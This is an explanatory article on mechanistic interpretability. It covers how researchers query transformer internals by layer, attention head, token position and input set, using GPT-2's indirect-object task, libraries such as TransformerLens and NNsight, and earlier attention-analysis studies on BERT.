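# Querying model internals by selecting layers, attention heads and input subsets

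## The parts of a transformer that can be inspected, and what "local" and "global" mean

A neural network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic steps, and anyone with a copy of the network can record every number it computes. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain those computations in terms people can follow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that examines a network's internals, study two kinds of numbers: activations, which the network computes for each input, and weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input.

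Activations are easy to record but hard to interpret, partly because even a small language model produces more than a million of them on one short sentence. Researchers therefore tend to use localised queries, which ask about one piece at a time, such as one component in one layer, at the last word of the sentence, on fifty examples. A global explanation is an account of a model or component that is meant to hold across all inputs. What researchers can learn from a localised query depends on what the pieces are and how they fit together.

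### From a prompt to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. The one that interpretability researchers have studied most closely is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has only 124 million parameters, according to NVIDIA's *GPT-2* page. Much of the work on it concerns a single kind of sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model short prompts to continue. A typical one reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their question was how the model arrives at "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification because the right answer is the person who receives the drink.

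Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same model and task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. A difference in scoring may well explain the gap, because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still give its top score to "the".

A transformer works on tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries by default, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The prompt about Mary and John happens to split into one token per word and one for the comma, 14 in total. Researchers often put a start-of-text marker in front. GPT-2 was not trained with one there, but TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability software library, adds it because the model often behaves more stably that way. With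 the marker at position 0, the prompt has 15 tokens, with "Mary" at position 2, "John" at 4 and 10, and the final "to" at 14.

For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every position. Each of the 12 layers has an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, and each block reads from the stream and adds its result back to it. The stream does no processing itself, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel through which all the layers pass information.

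An MLP block works on one position at a time. It projects the stream into a space that is typically four times wider, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and projects back down. Only attention carries information between positions, and in models like GPT-2 it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. So if the model predicts "Mary" at position 14, one or more attention heads must have carried information about that name forward from position 2.

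After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into 50,257 scores called logits, one per vocabulary entry, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Because every block only adds to the stream, and because the unembedding is linear, the score for "Mary" splits into a sum:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) = \Big(x_0 + \sum_{\text{144 heads}} h + \sum_{\text{12 MLPs}} m\Big)\cdot u_{\text{Mary}}$$

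Here $x_0$ is the starting vector at position 14, $h$ and $m$ are the vectors that each head and each MLP added there, and $u_{\text{Mary}}$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for "Mary". The formula leaves out constant bias terms. A normalisation step also rescales the stream before each block and before the unembedding, by a factor that depends on the stream. The split is exact only if the analyst fixes the factor before the unembedding at its value on this prompt.

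Most work on the task uses the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. According to TransformerLens, the model also computes other things at position 14, such as whether a name comes next at all, and the subtraction cancels out anything that raises both names' scores equally.

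### Where a head draws from, and what it copies

Each attention block in GPT-2 small contains 12 heads that run in parallel, which makes 144 in the whole model. Researchers label them by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ in a form equivalent to this:

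$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O, \qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_{j\le i}\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

The right-hand formula determines which positions the head reads from. The head multiplies the stream at the current position by $W_Q$ to get a query, and the stream at each available position by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, called the attention pattern. $d_{\text{head}}$ is the width of a head, which is 64 in GPT-2 small.

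The left-hand formula determines what the head copies. $W_V$ reduces the residual stream at position $j$ from 768 numbers to 64, $W_O$ expands the result back to 768, and the head sums the results across positions in proportion to the attention weights. Researchers call the computation of the weights the query-key (QK) circuit and the computation of what is copied the output-value (OV) circuit.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how cleanly we can separate where an attention head reads from and what information it moves. Suppose we run a model made only of attention layers and save every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in computing the attention patterns.

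The split also causes visible errors. If one head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies from "keep" cannot depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

A head's attention pattern shows which tokens it reads from, but not how its output affects the prediction. On the prompt about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found heads that put heavy weight on "Mary" and raise its score. They also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to the names in the same way but lower their scores.

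### The four choices behind a query

To make a localised query, a researcher chooses a site, a token position, an input set and an operation. The site is a place in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 5 or the output of one head. The token position must be specified because every head runs at every position. On a 15-token prompt, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small give 2,160 head-position pairs to choose from. The input set is the prompt or prompts on which the model runs. The operation is what the researcher does with the activation, which may be to read it directly, decode it into words or labels, or change it and let the rest of the network run.

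A researcher might select head 9.9 at position 14, with the prompt about Mary and John as the only input. Reading the head's attention pattern at that position returns 15 weights. To decode the head's output, the researcher could multiply it by the unembedding matrix and list the words whose scores it raises. To change the output, the researcher could set it to zero and measure how much the logit difference changes. Software libraries differ in how users specify these choices, but the user always has to choose a component, a position, a set of inputs and an operation.

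*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) specifies an activation in nearly the same way, by input sequence, position, model and layer. Specifying a single head requires one more coordinate. The method then copies the activation into a second run, which requires choosing a target prompt, a position in it, a target model, a layer of that model, and a function that may transform the vector on the way. Many older techniques are special cases of this method. Zeroing an activation, for instance, means choosing a function that always returns zero. Writing out these choices helps when comparing studies, since two that seem to disagree about a layer may have made one of the choices differently.

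### Feature, circuit, ablation, faithfulness

Researchers look for features inside activations, but they define the word differently. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* uses it for a property of the input, such as "this text is Python code". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally influences behaviour related to it. In practice, researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in that space that appears to represent one concept. They moved from single neurons to directions because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This working definition often holds, but Barez and colleagues list concepts that no single direction captures.

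Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with another value, and the result depends on which value is used. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of what they receive. They instead used the component's average output over similar sentences in which three unrelated names replaced Mary, John and John. This removes the information about which name a head was carrying but keeps the information that it was carrying a name. An ablation experiment therefore measures the importance of whatever information the replacement leaves out, which may be less than everything the component does.

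A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers think is responsible for a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task has 26 heads and covers 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position. They tested it by ablating the heads outside it and checking whether the circuit alone could still do the task.

That is a test of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. A common score compares three runs:

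$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{L(\text{circuit})-L(\text{corrupted})}{L(\text{model})-L(\text{corrupted})}$$

$L$ is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, and "corrupted" means the full model run on a prompt without the crucial clue. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the model, and 0 means it does no better than the model without the clue. The score can be unreliable on single questions. In one example from Wu and Barez (2025), *Query Circuits*, $L$ was −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the corrupted run and 0.10 for the circuit, which gave the circuit a score of 2.15. Their own measure penalises overshooting as much as undershooting and gives that circuit a score of 0. Both measures are based only on outputs, so they can't distinguish between different computations that produce the same output.

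### Local to a place, or local to an input

"Local" has two meanings in this literature, and writers switch between them. The older meaning concerns inputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls a model globally interpretable if people can follow its whole logic, and locally interpretable if they can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. The other meaning concerns a place in the network, as when a researcher localises a behaviour to layer 9.

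This confusion affects how people classify methods. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) sensibly treats the mechanism under study and the scope of the explanation as separate properties, but lists activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input, as a global method. Ferrando and colleagues cover the same technique under methods that find the components behind a specific prediction, and note that the literature commonly calls this a "local explanation". Both labels are defensible because researchers patch one prompt at a time and then often average the results over many prompts.

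It is simpler to keep two axes. One asks how much of the network the account covers, and the other how many inputs.

| | One prompt | All text |
|---|---|---|
| One place in the network | The attention pattern of head 9.9 at the final "to" | The main role of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small |
| The whole network | A circuit for one exam question | A complete account of the model |

The top right cell shows that the two meanings are independent, because its example explains a single attention head across a very wide range of inputs. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 over a large sample of ordinary web text. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the context, the head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. The researchers deleted everything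 the head does except this mechanism and found that 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

Wu and Barez searched the whole network for the connections behind the model's answer to a single question. On average, 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

The bottom right cell of the table is nearly empty. Elhage and colleagues come closest to filling it, with toy models that have one attention layer and no MLPs. They say they understand the algorithm completely, as one might with a giant linear regression, but a single head's table of token-to-token effects has about 2.5 billion entries. People settle for less with larger systems. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) observes that the goal of global methods is commonly reduced to understanding a model module by module,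 which corresponds to the row above.

The columns are the two ends of a scale. An analyst can start with attention weights on one prompt and pool them over a dataset. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) uses this example to show how local evidence can support a global interpretation. The 26-head circuit falls between the two ends because Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates. Wu and Barez call circuits of this type global, though they are global only over one task, not over all text.

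### Why narrow a query, and what it takes for granted

The most obvious reason to inspect only part of a model is the amount of computation required. Wu and Barez count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small. Scoring a connection directly takes two runs of the model, so scoring them all takes about 65,000 runs for a single prompt. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, still a small model by current standards, has 386,713 connections.

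Being precise about token positions matters as much. In the Mary-and-John circuit, some heads act at the second "John" and others at the final "to", so averaging over all 15 positions would dilute the signal from both.

A narrow query is also well suited to testing a specific hypothesis. TransformerLens describes two ways in which a model might avoid answering "John". An MLP could delete the repeated name from the residual stream, or a signal that the name is a repeat could steer an attention head away from it and towards "Mary". MLPs should supply most of the logit difference at position 14 in the first case, and attention heads should in the second. One localised query showed that attention heads supplied most of it.

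All of this assumes that the behaviour is located in a few parts of the model. Nanda reports that this is true of a surprising number of behaviours, but warns that it is false for many others. If a behaviour is spread thinly over the whole model, a query about one head will return a small number that is accurate but does little to explain the behaviour.

Narrowing the study to one part of a network can also mislead, because the other parts may behave differently when a researcher intervenes on it. When Wang and colleagues ablated the main heads that copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that normally do little copied the name instead. A researcher who judged the main heads by the drop in performance would have underestimated their importance.

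The choice of inputs also affects what can be learned about a head. Head 10.7, which McDougall and colleagues described over ordinary text, is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues had found lowering the model's score for the right answer. That observation was correct on their prompts, where earlier heads predict "Mary" and 10.7 lowers the score for "Mary" because the name is already in the sentence. Over a wider range of text, the same behavior reduces the model's errors, which could not have been learned from sentences about Mary and John.

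## How tools select layers, heads, positions and inputs

A model normally returns only its final scores and discards the activations that produced them. To query one place inside the model, a researcher has to access the activations there while it is running. Most researchers do this with a few lines of code using an interpretability library, though some tools let users click on a diagram instead.

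### Hooks

A hook is a function that a user attaches to a named point in the network. It runs each time the computation reaches that point. TransformerLens, the library used in the tutorial on the Mary-and-John prompt, places these points throughout a transformer. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, each point is a module that passes its input on unchanged, so it has no effect until a user attaches a hook.

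Suppose a user attaches a function to the hook point in layer 5 that holds the outputs of the 12 heads. The model runs through layers 0 to 4. Layer 5 computes its head outputs as a tensor, an array of numbers with several axes, and the hook point passes this tensor to the user's function. If the function returns nothing, the original tensor continues through the network. If it returns a tensor of the same shape, the rest of the model uses the new one.

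Hooks can read, edit or replace activations. A reading hook copies the tensor into a dictionary called a cache without changing the run. An editing hook changes some of the tensor's values, for instance by setting one head's output to zero. A replacing hook swaps in a tensor that the user saved from another prompt, which is called activation patching. Hooks can also run on the backward pass and receive gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly.

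When a user attaches a hook for a single run, TransformerLens removes it automatically afterwards, but a hook attached directly to the model stays until the user removes it. If the user forgot to remove a hook that zeroes a head, it would change every later result in the session without producing an error.

Until April 2026, TransformerLens rebuilt each supported model inside a single transformer implementation, and any difference from the original could introduce bugs. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the replacement, TransformerBridge, which runs the original Hugging Face model and attaches hook points around it. The new version supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

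### Selecting layer 5, head 3, token 9

In TransformerLens 3.0, a user can read the output of one head at one token like this:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)

prompt = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
name = "blocks.5.attn.hook_z"
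logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt, names_filter=name)
z = cache[name][0, 9, 3]      # prompt 0, token 9, head 3
```

The name selects the layer and the type of activation. The name filter determines which tensors the library keeps, and the indices select one prompt, one token and one head from the tensor. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode` registers the library's older hook names and gives the heads their own axis. With `no_processing=True`, the call leaves the model's weights unchanged.

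The filter can also be a list of names or a function that tests every name in the model. For example, a function that accepts names ending in `hook_pattern` keeps the attention patterns of all 12 layers.

The result, `z`, is a vector of 64 numbers, the head's output before $W_O$ expands it. Multiplying `z` by that head's $W_O$ gives the head's contribution to the residual stream.

The order of the indices varies between tensors. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the position before the head for queries, keys and values, and `hook_z` follows the same order. For attention patterns, the head comes first, then the query position and the key position. If the user swaps the 3 and the 9 in the code above, the library still returns a valid vector, but for head 9 at token 3 instead of head 3 at token 9.

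If the user caches `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` instead, the index `[..., 3, 9, :]` returns the attention weights of head 3 at token 9. The last five of these 15 weights are zero because they belong to later tokens.

To edit the same site, the user writes a function and attaches it for one run:

```python
def zero_head(z, hook):
    z[:, 9, 3, :] = 0
    return z

new_logits = model.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=[(name, zero_head)])
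```

Replacing the 9 with a colon would zero the head at every token, which is a different experiment.

In TransformerLens 3.0, the preferred name for the residual stream after layer 5 is `blocks.5.hook_out`, but the older name, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, also works. The name `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` is ambiguous because TransformerLens lists it once as the residual stream after attention and again as the output of the attention block. The residual stream is a running total, while the block's output is only what attention added to it. A user can check which one the library returns by subtracting the stream that entered the layer. If the attention block's contribution remains, the library returned the residual stream.

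### How much there is to store

Selecting a few tensors is partly a matter of memory. An attention pattern has one weight for every pair of token positions, so its size grows with the square of the prompt's length. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens. At that length, with four bytes per number, the patterns of all 144 heads take

$$144\times 1{,}024\times 1{,}024\times 4\ \text{bytes}=603{,}979{,}776\ \text{bytes}\approx 604\ \text{MB}.$$

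One head's attention pattern takes about 4.2 MB per prompt, and its attention weights at one token take about 4 KB. Over 10,000 such prompts, the patterns of all heads take about 6 TB, one head's patterns take 42 GB, and one head's weights at one token take 41 MB. A researcher who knows which head and token matter can therefore study a large input set on a laptop.

A name filter selects whole tensors, so keeping the attention pattern of layer 5 saves all 12 heads, about 50 MB per prompt. To store less, the user can write a hook that copies only head 3's part of the tensor. A filter saves memory but not computation, because the model still runs to the end. To save computation too, the user can tell the library to stop the run at a chosen layer.

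The vectors that heads add to the residual stream also take a lot of memory. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 64-number outputs of all 144 heads take about 38 MB, but expanding each to the residual stream's 768 numbers raises the total to 453 MB. TransformerLens computes the expanded vectors only if the user turns on a setting that, according to its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, "can easily burn through GPU memory".

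### Sending the query to a remote model

Many models are too big to run on a researcher's own hardware, even for a small query. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024) note that running a 530-billion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. They also surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on the MMLU exam benchmark. Better open models were available, so they suspect cost and engineering difficulty were part of the reason.

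NNsight separates the query from the model. A user writes ordinary Python inside a block that describes what to do when the model runs. The 2024 version records these operations in an intervention graph. Some connections carry values from the model into the user's calculation, and others carry results back into the model. The graph cannot contain loops, so an edit to layer 3 cannot depend on a value that layer 10 computes later in the same run.

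A user can run the graph locally or add `remote=True`, which sends it as a text file to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that keeps large models loaded. The server inserts the user's operations into the model's computation and returns only the values the user marked for saving. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models of up to 405 billion parameters.

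In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the user sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the". The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The request contains a layer, a position, three neuron numbers and one new value, so it is far smaller than the activations it affects.

Sending the request to the model also avoids a lot of network traffic. Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, could return the residual stream to the user for editing, but the user had to send it back before the run could continue. NDIF was much faster than Petals at activation patching and about equal at ordinary inference. For models of about 3 billion parameters or more, NDIF was also faster than running the same experiment on a dedicated machine, but for smaller models the delay from communicating with the server outweighed the benefit.

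For models that fit on one machine, the choice of library made little difference to query speed. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four libraries tested took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds to patch a batch of 32 Mary-and-John prompts. TransformerLens, in a version before 3.0, took about 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 6 for NNsight, probably because it converted the weights to its own format.

NNsight no longer works exactly as the 2024 paper describes. According to the project's NNsight guide, the user's code now runs directly in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value the model has not yet computed. The user therefore has to request values in the order the model computes them. Code that requests layer 5 and then layer 2 will fail because layer 2 has already run.

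The query for layer 5, head 3, token 9 looks like this in a recent version of NNsight:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
with model.trace(prompt):
    z = model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj.input[0, 9, 192:256].save()
```

NNsight follows the structure of the original model, so it works with any PyTorch network, including non-transformers, but the user has to know how each network arranges its activations. For example, GPT-2's code joins the outputs of the 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, where head 3 occupies numbers 192 to 255, counting from 0.

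Specialised tools that offer fewer choices can be much faster. *vLLM-Lens* (2026) adds hooks to vLLM, a program for running language models at high speed. It reads and edits only the residual stream, so users can't select individual attention heads. Its developers tested it by generating 1,000 responses from a 30-billion-parameter model and saving one layer's residual stream. It was 8.1 times faster than plain Hugging Face code and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. However, the developers had tuned it on the same computers, and a newer version of NNsight matched its speed on one GPU. They also ran it on Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters.

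### Searching by input

A researcher who has found an interesting neuron often wants to know which inputs activate it most. This is a database query on a table with a row for every input and a column for every neuron, and it returns the rows with the highest values in a chosen column. The table may be too large to store and too slow to recompute. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so saving their activations on a million tokens of text would take about 147 GB.

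Summarising groups of rows can make such a table manageable. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) did this in *ActiVis*, a visual tool they built for engineers at Facebook. The user picks a layer from a diagram of the network, then defines subsets of the data, for example by correct label or a property of the input. ActiVis displays a grid with a row for each subset and a column for each neuron, shaded by the neuron's average activation on that subset. The user can sort the columns to see which neurons respond most strongly to one subset, and can add individual examples as rows.

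Averaging activations over subsets of inputs is useful for debugging. If a classifier gets a question wrong, an engineer can compare the neuron activations for that question with the averages for its correct category and for the category the model chose, then look for the neurons that differ. But an average doesn't show how activations vary within a subset. A neuron that fires strongly on a tenth of the inputs can have the same average as one that fires weakly on all of them.

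*DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021) finds the inputs that most strongly activate any group of neurons in a layer, or the inputs that activate the group most similarly to a given example. It returns exact results without storing every activation.

To build its index, DeepEverest runs the network over the dataset once. For each neuron, it sorts the inputs by activation and divides them into partitions of equal size. It then stores each input's partition number and each partition's highest and lowest activations, and discards most of the exact values. With 64 partitions, a partition number takes 6 bits, whereas an exact activation usually takes 32.

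Suppose the dataset has 10,000 images and the user wants the 20 that most activate one neuron. All 20 must be in the top partition, which contains about 156 images. DeepEverest reruns the network on only those images to get their exact activations, then returns the 20 with the highest.

When a query involves several neurons, an image may be in the top partition for one and a much lower partition for another. The system works through the partitions from the top, computing exact scores as it goes. It uses the stored limits to find the highest score any unexamined image could reach, and it can stop once the twentieth-best image so far scores higher than that.

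He et al. report that, in tests on image classifiers, DeepEverest used less than 20% of the storage needed to keep every activation and sped up individual queries by up to 63 times. A language model would be harder to search this way because every token in every text needs its own row, and recomputing a row means running the model on all the text before that token.

In *Query Languages for Neural Networks*, Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024) compare what two approaches to querying neural networks, both based on first-order logic, can express. The first treats the network as a black box, so queries can only be about the relation between inputs and outputs, such as whether raising one input can ever lower the output. The second treats the network as a graph with weighted connections, and its queries can add up those weights, much as SQL adds up a column. In general, each approach can express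 some queries that the other cannot. For networks with a fixed number of layers and piecewise linear activation functions, however, they proved that the second can answer all of the first's linear queries. The result is theoretical and does not provide a practical way to search a language model.

### Selecting by clicking

With code, the user has to know where to look. Graphical tools can help by drawing the model's computation on one prompt and letting the user explore it.

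Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built the *LM Transparency Tool* around a graph with tokens along one axis and layers along the other. The user enters a prompt and clicks on a predicted token. The tool traces the prediction backwards and draws only the connections that contributed more than an adjustable threshold. Clicking on a point in the graph shows the words that the logit lens decodes from the residual stream there. Clicking on an attention or MLP block shows which of its heads or neurons contributed most, and selecting one shows the words whose scores it raises or lowers.

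This order of work saves the user from inspecting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, or the thousands in a larger model. But it also hides any component that scores even slightly below the threshold on the tool's measure of contribution, so lowering the threshold is a useful check before concluding that a head played no part.

*InTraVisTo*, by Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), starts from a grid of decoded words, with a cell for every layer and token position. Each cell contains the word that the model's internal vector most resembles at that point. The user can choose which vector within each layer to decode and how to decode it. A second view shows the flow of information between components as a Sankey diagram, in which wider bands represent larger contributions. The user can easily find the layer where an answer first appears in the grid, then follow the bands back to see where it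 came from.

Some newer interfaces are more specialised, such as HeadVis for attention heads and attribution-graph viewers for features. All of these tools have built-in choices that a programmer would have to write out, including how to decode a vector and how to measure a contribution. A user who wants to repeat a finding in code needs to know those choices.

### Why the same query can return different numbers

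The TransformerLens and NNsight examples above both select layer 5, head 3, token 9 on the same prompt, but they return different vectors. TransformerLens adds a start-of-text marker by default, so token 9 is the comma after "store". NNsight uses GPT-2's own tokenizer, which adds no marker, so token 9 is the second "John".

Changing the index to 8 in NNsight would select the comma, but the numbers would still differ because the marker is an extra token that heads can attend to. Many heads put most of their weight on the first position when there is nothing useful to copy. To compare the two libraries, the user has to give both the same list of tokens. The marker can cause a mismatch even within TransformerLens, which adds it when caching activations from a string but not when generating text.

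Tokenisation can shift positions too. GPT-2 treats "hello", " hello" and "Hello" as three different tokens, and a long name may take two or three tokens where "Mary" takes one. If a researcher replaces "Mary" with such a name, every later word moves, and position 14 no longer holds the final "to". TransformerLens has a function that finds the position of a given token, but it returns the first match by default. On the Mary-and-John prompt, a search for " John" returns position 4, but the researcher may need the repeated name at position 10. Printing the tokens next to their positions takes one line of code and reveals most of these errors.

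The model's weights can also differ between two runs that make identical predictions. Older versions of TransformerLens rewrote the weights when loading a model, to make the activations easier to interpret. Version 3.0 leaves the weights unchanged unless the user requests the old processing. This is "the biggest behavioral change" for existing users, according to TransformerLens. If a researcher moves code to the new version by changing only the line that loads the model, the code can therefore run without errors but give different results.

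The most important part of this processing is called folding. After rescaling the stream, GPT-2's normalisation step also multiplies each number by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. The next step multiplies the result by a weight matrix $W$. Folding moves the scale and the bias into that next step:

$$(\hat{x}\odot\gamma+\beta)\,W=\hat{x}\,\big(\operatorname{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big)+\beta W$$

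Here $\hat{x}$ is the normalised stream, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. Both sides are equal, so the model's predictions stay the same. But the matrix has changed, which matters when multiplying a head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which words the head makes more likely.

A toy example with a stream of only two numbers shows that leaving out the learned scale can reverse a result. Suppose a head writes (2, 1), and the unembedding for "Mary" minus that for "John" is (1, −1). Their dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, so the head seems to favour "Mary". If the learned scale is (0.5, 3), the folded direction is (0.5, −3) and the dot product is 1 − 3 = −2, so the head actually favours "John". TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give wrong results for this type of analysis and recommends turning the processing on.

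Some tools need the model loaded without folding the normalisation scale into its weights. Tuned Lens, which decodes the residual stream at intermediate layers, applies the final normalisation itself, including the scale, so its tutorial turns folding off to avoid applying the scale twice.

The library can also centre the weights by subtracting their average. Centring the unembedding matrix removes anything that raises the scores (logits) of all words equally. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* notes that this changes the logits but not the log probabilities. A head that adds 5 to every word's score appears to support "Mary" before centring and has no effect on the score afterwards. Centring doesn't change the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

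Another processing step can change the result of an ablation. Each head adds a constant vector to what it copies, and because its attention weights sum to one, this constant does not depend on where the head attends. The step moves these constants out of the heads and into a shared bias for the layer. If a researcher then sets head 3's output to zero, its constant remains in the layer, whereas with raw weights the same code removes it. The processed and raw models make the same predictions before the ablation but may differ after it.

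A researcher should therefore report whether the processing was on. It is also best to decide whether to use it before starting, because the library cannot undo it without reloading the model, and a second call to the function repeats the centring.

Whether a hook can read attention patterns also depends on how the program computes attention. Many programs use fast attention code that calculates the weights in small blocks and discards each block after use. This avoids storing the 604 MB of patterns, but leaves no patterns for a hook to read. TransformerLens forces the model to use the slower "eager" method, which computes the full pattern. NNsight passes the user's choice on to Hugging Face, so a user who wants attention patterns has to select the eager method.

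The two methods add numbers in a different order, so their rounding errors differ. According to TransformerLens, the discrepancy is about 0.001 in 32-bit arithmetic. That is negligible compared with GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on the Mary-and-John task, but it could change the ranking of two heads whose measured effects are almost equal.

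## Watching what a chosen attention head attends to

The simplest way to study an attention head is to run the model on some text and look at the head's attention pattern. This takes one run per prompt and doesn't change the model. The pattern is easy to display because each weight links one token to another. Much early work of this kind was on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

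### Heads that follow grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention patterns of all 144 heads in the base-sized BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Some heads attended to tokens based on their position. Four put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one.

To test whether heads track grammar, they used newspaper sentences in which annotators had marked how the words depend on each other. For each word, they found the other word that a head attended to most and checked whether the annotators had linked the two. They compared the results with those of the best fixed rule, such as always choosing the next word.

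| Link | Best head (layer-head) | Head's accuracy | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" or "a" to its noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition to its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All links | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The last column matters because it shows how well a fixed rule does on the same task. Always choosing the next word works almost as well as head 4-10, which looks as if it has learned how nouns modify each other. Heads 8-10 and 8-11 do far better than any fixed rule, although nobody trained BERT on grammar. Head 5-4 linked a phrase to an earlier mention of the same thing 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching identical words and 69% for a small set of hand-written rules.

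BertViz lets users browse patterns like these. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes the tool's three views. The model view shows a thumbnail of every head's pattern on one input, with a row for each layer. In the attention-head view, the user selects a layer and one or more heads, and the tool draws lines between tokens, with heavier lines for larger weights. Selecting a token hides the lines from all other tokens. The neuron view shows the individual values in the query and key vectors that produce a pattern.

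In GPT-2 small, users can quickly find heads with simple attention patterns. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) gives the example of head 4.11, which attends mainly to the previous token. The attention weights of head 1.10 decrease gradually with distance. In the neuron view, Vig noticed that this head's query vectors were almost the same for every token after the first, so its pattern hardly depends on the text's content. A few numbers in the vectors produced most of the decrease.

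Vig also used the tool to look for gender bias. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", one head attended strongly from "She" to "nurse", but from "He" it attended more to "doctor". In GPT-2's continuations, "she" was also the nurse and "he" the doctor. This match suggests that the head may influence the continuations, but a head with little influence on them could show the same pattern.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

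By 2019, many papers were presenting attention weights as heatmaps over the input, implying that the darkest words were the reason for the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Jain and Wallace mainly tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then apply a single attention layer to the resulting vectors. For each word, they compared the attention weight with the gradient and with the change in output when they deleted the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On one task with newsgroup posts, it was about 0.1. In simpler models that process each word separately, it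 was around 0.65 on both tasks. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent layers caused the low correlations, because the vector they produce for each word may contain information from all the others.

For the second test, they kept the rest of the model fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words. This often made little difference to the output. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. On one negative film review, the model had put a lot of weight on "waste". They found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same. There were exceptions. When a model had correctly detected diabetes from hospital notes, changing the attention did change the prediction, probably because only a few words in the notes indicated the diagnosis.

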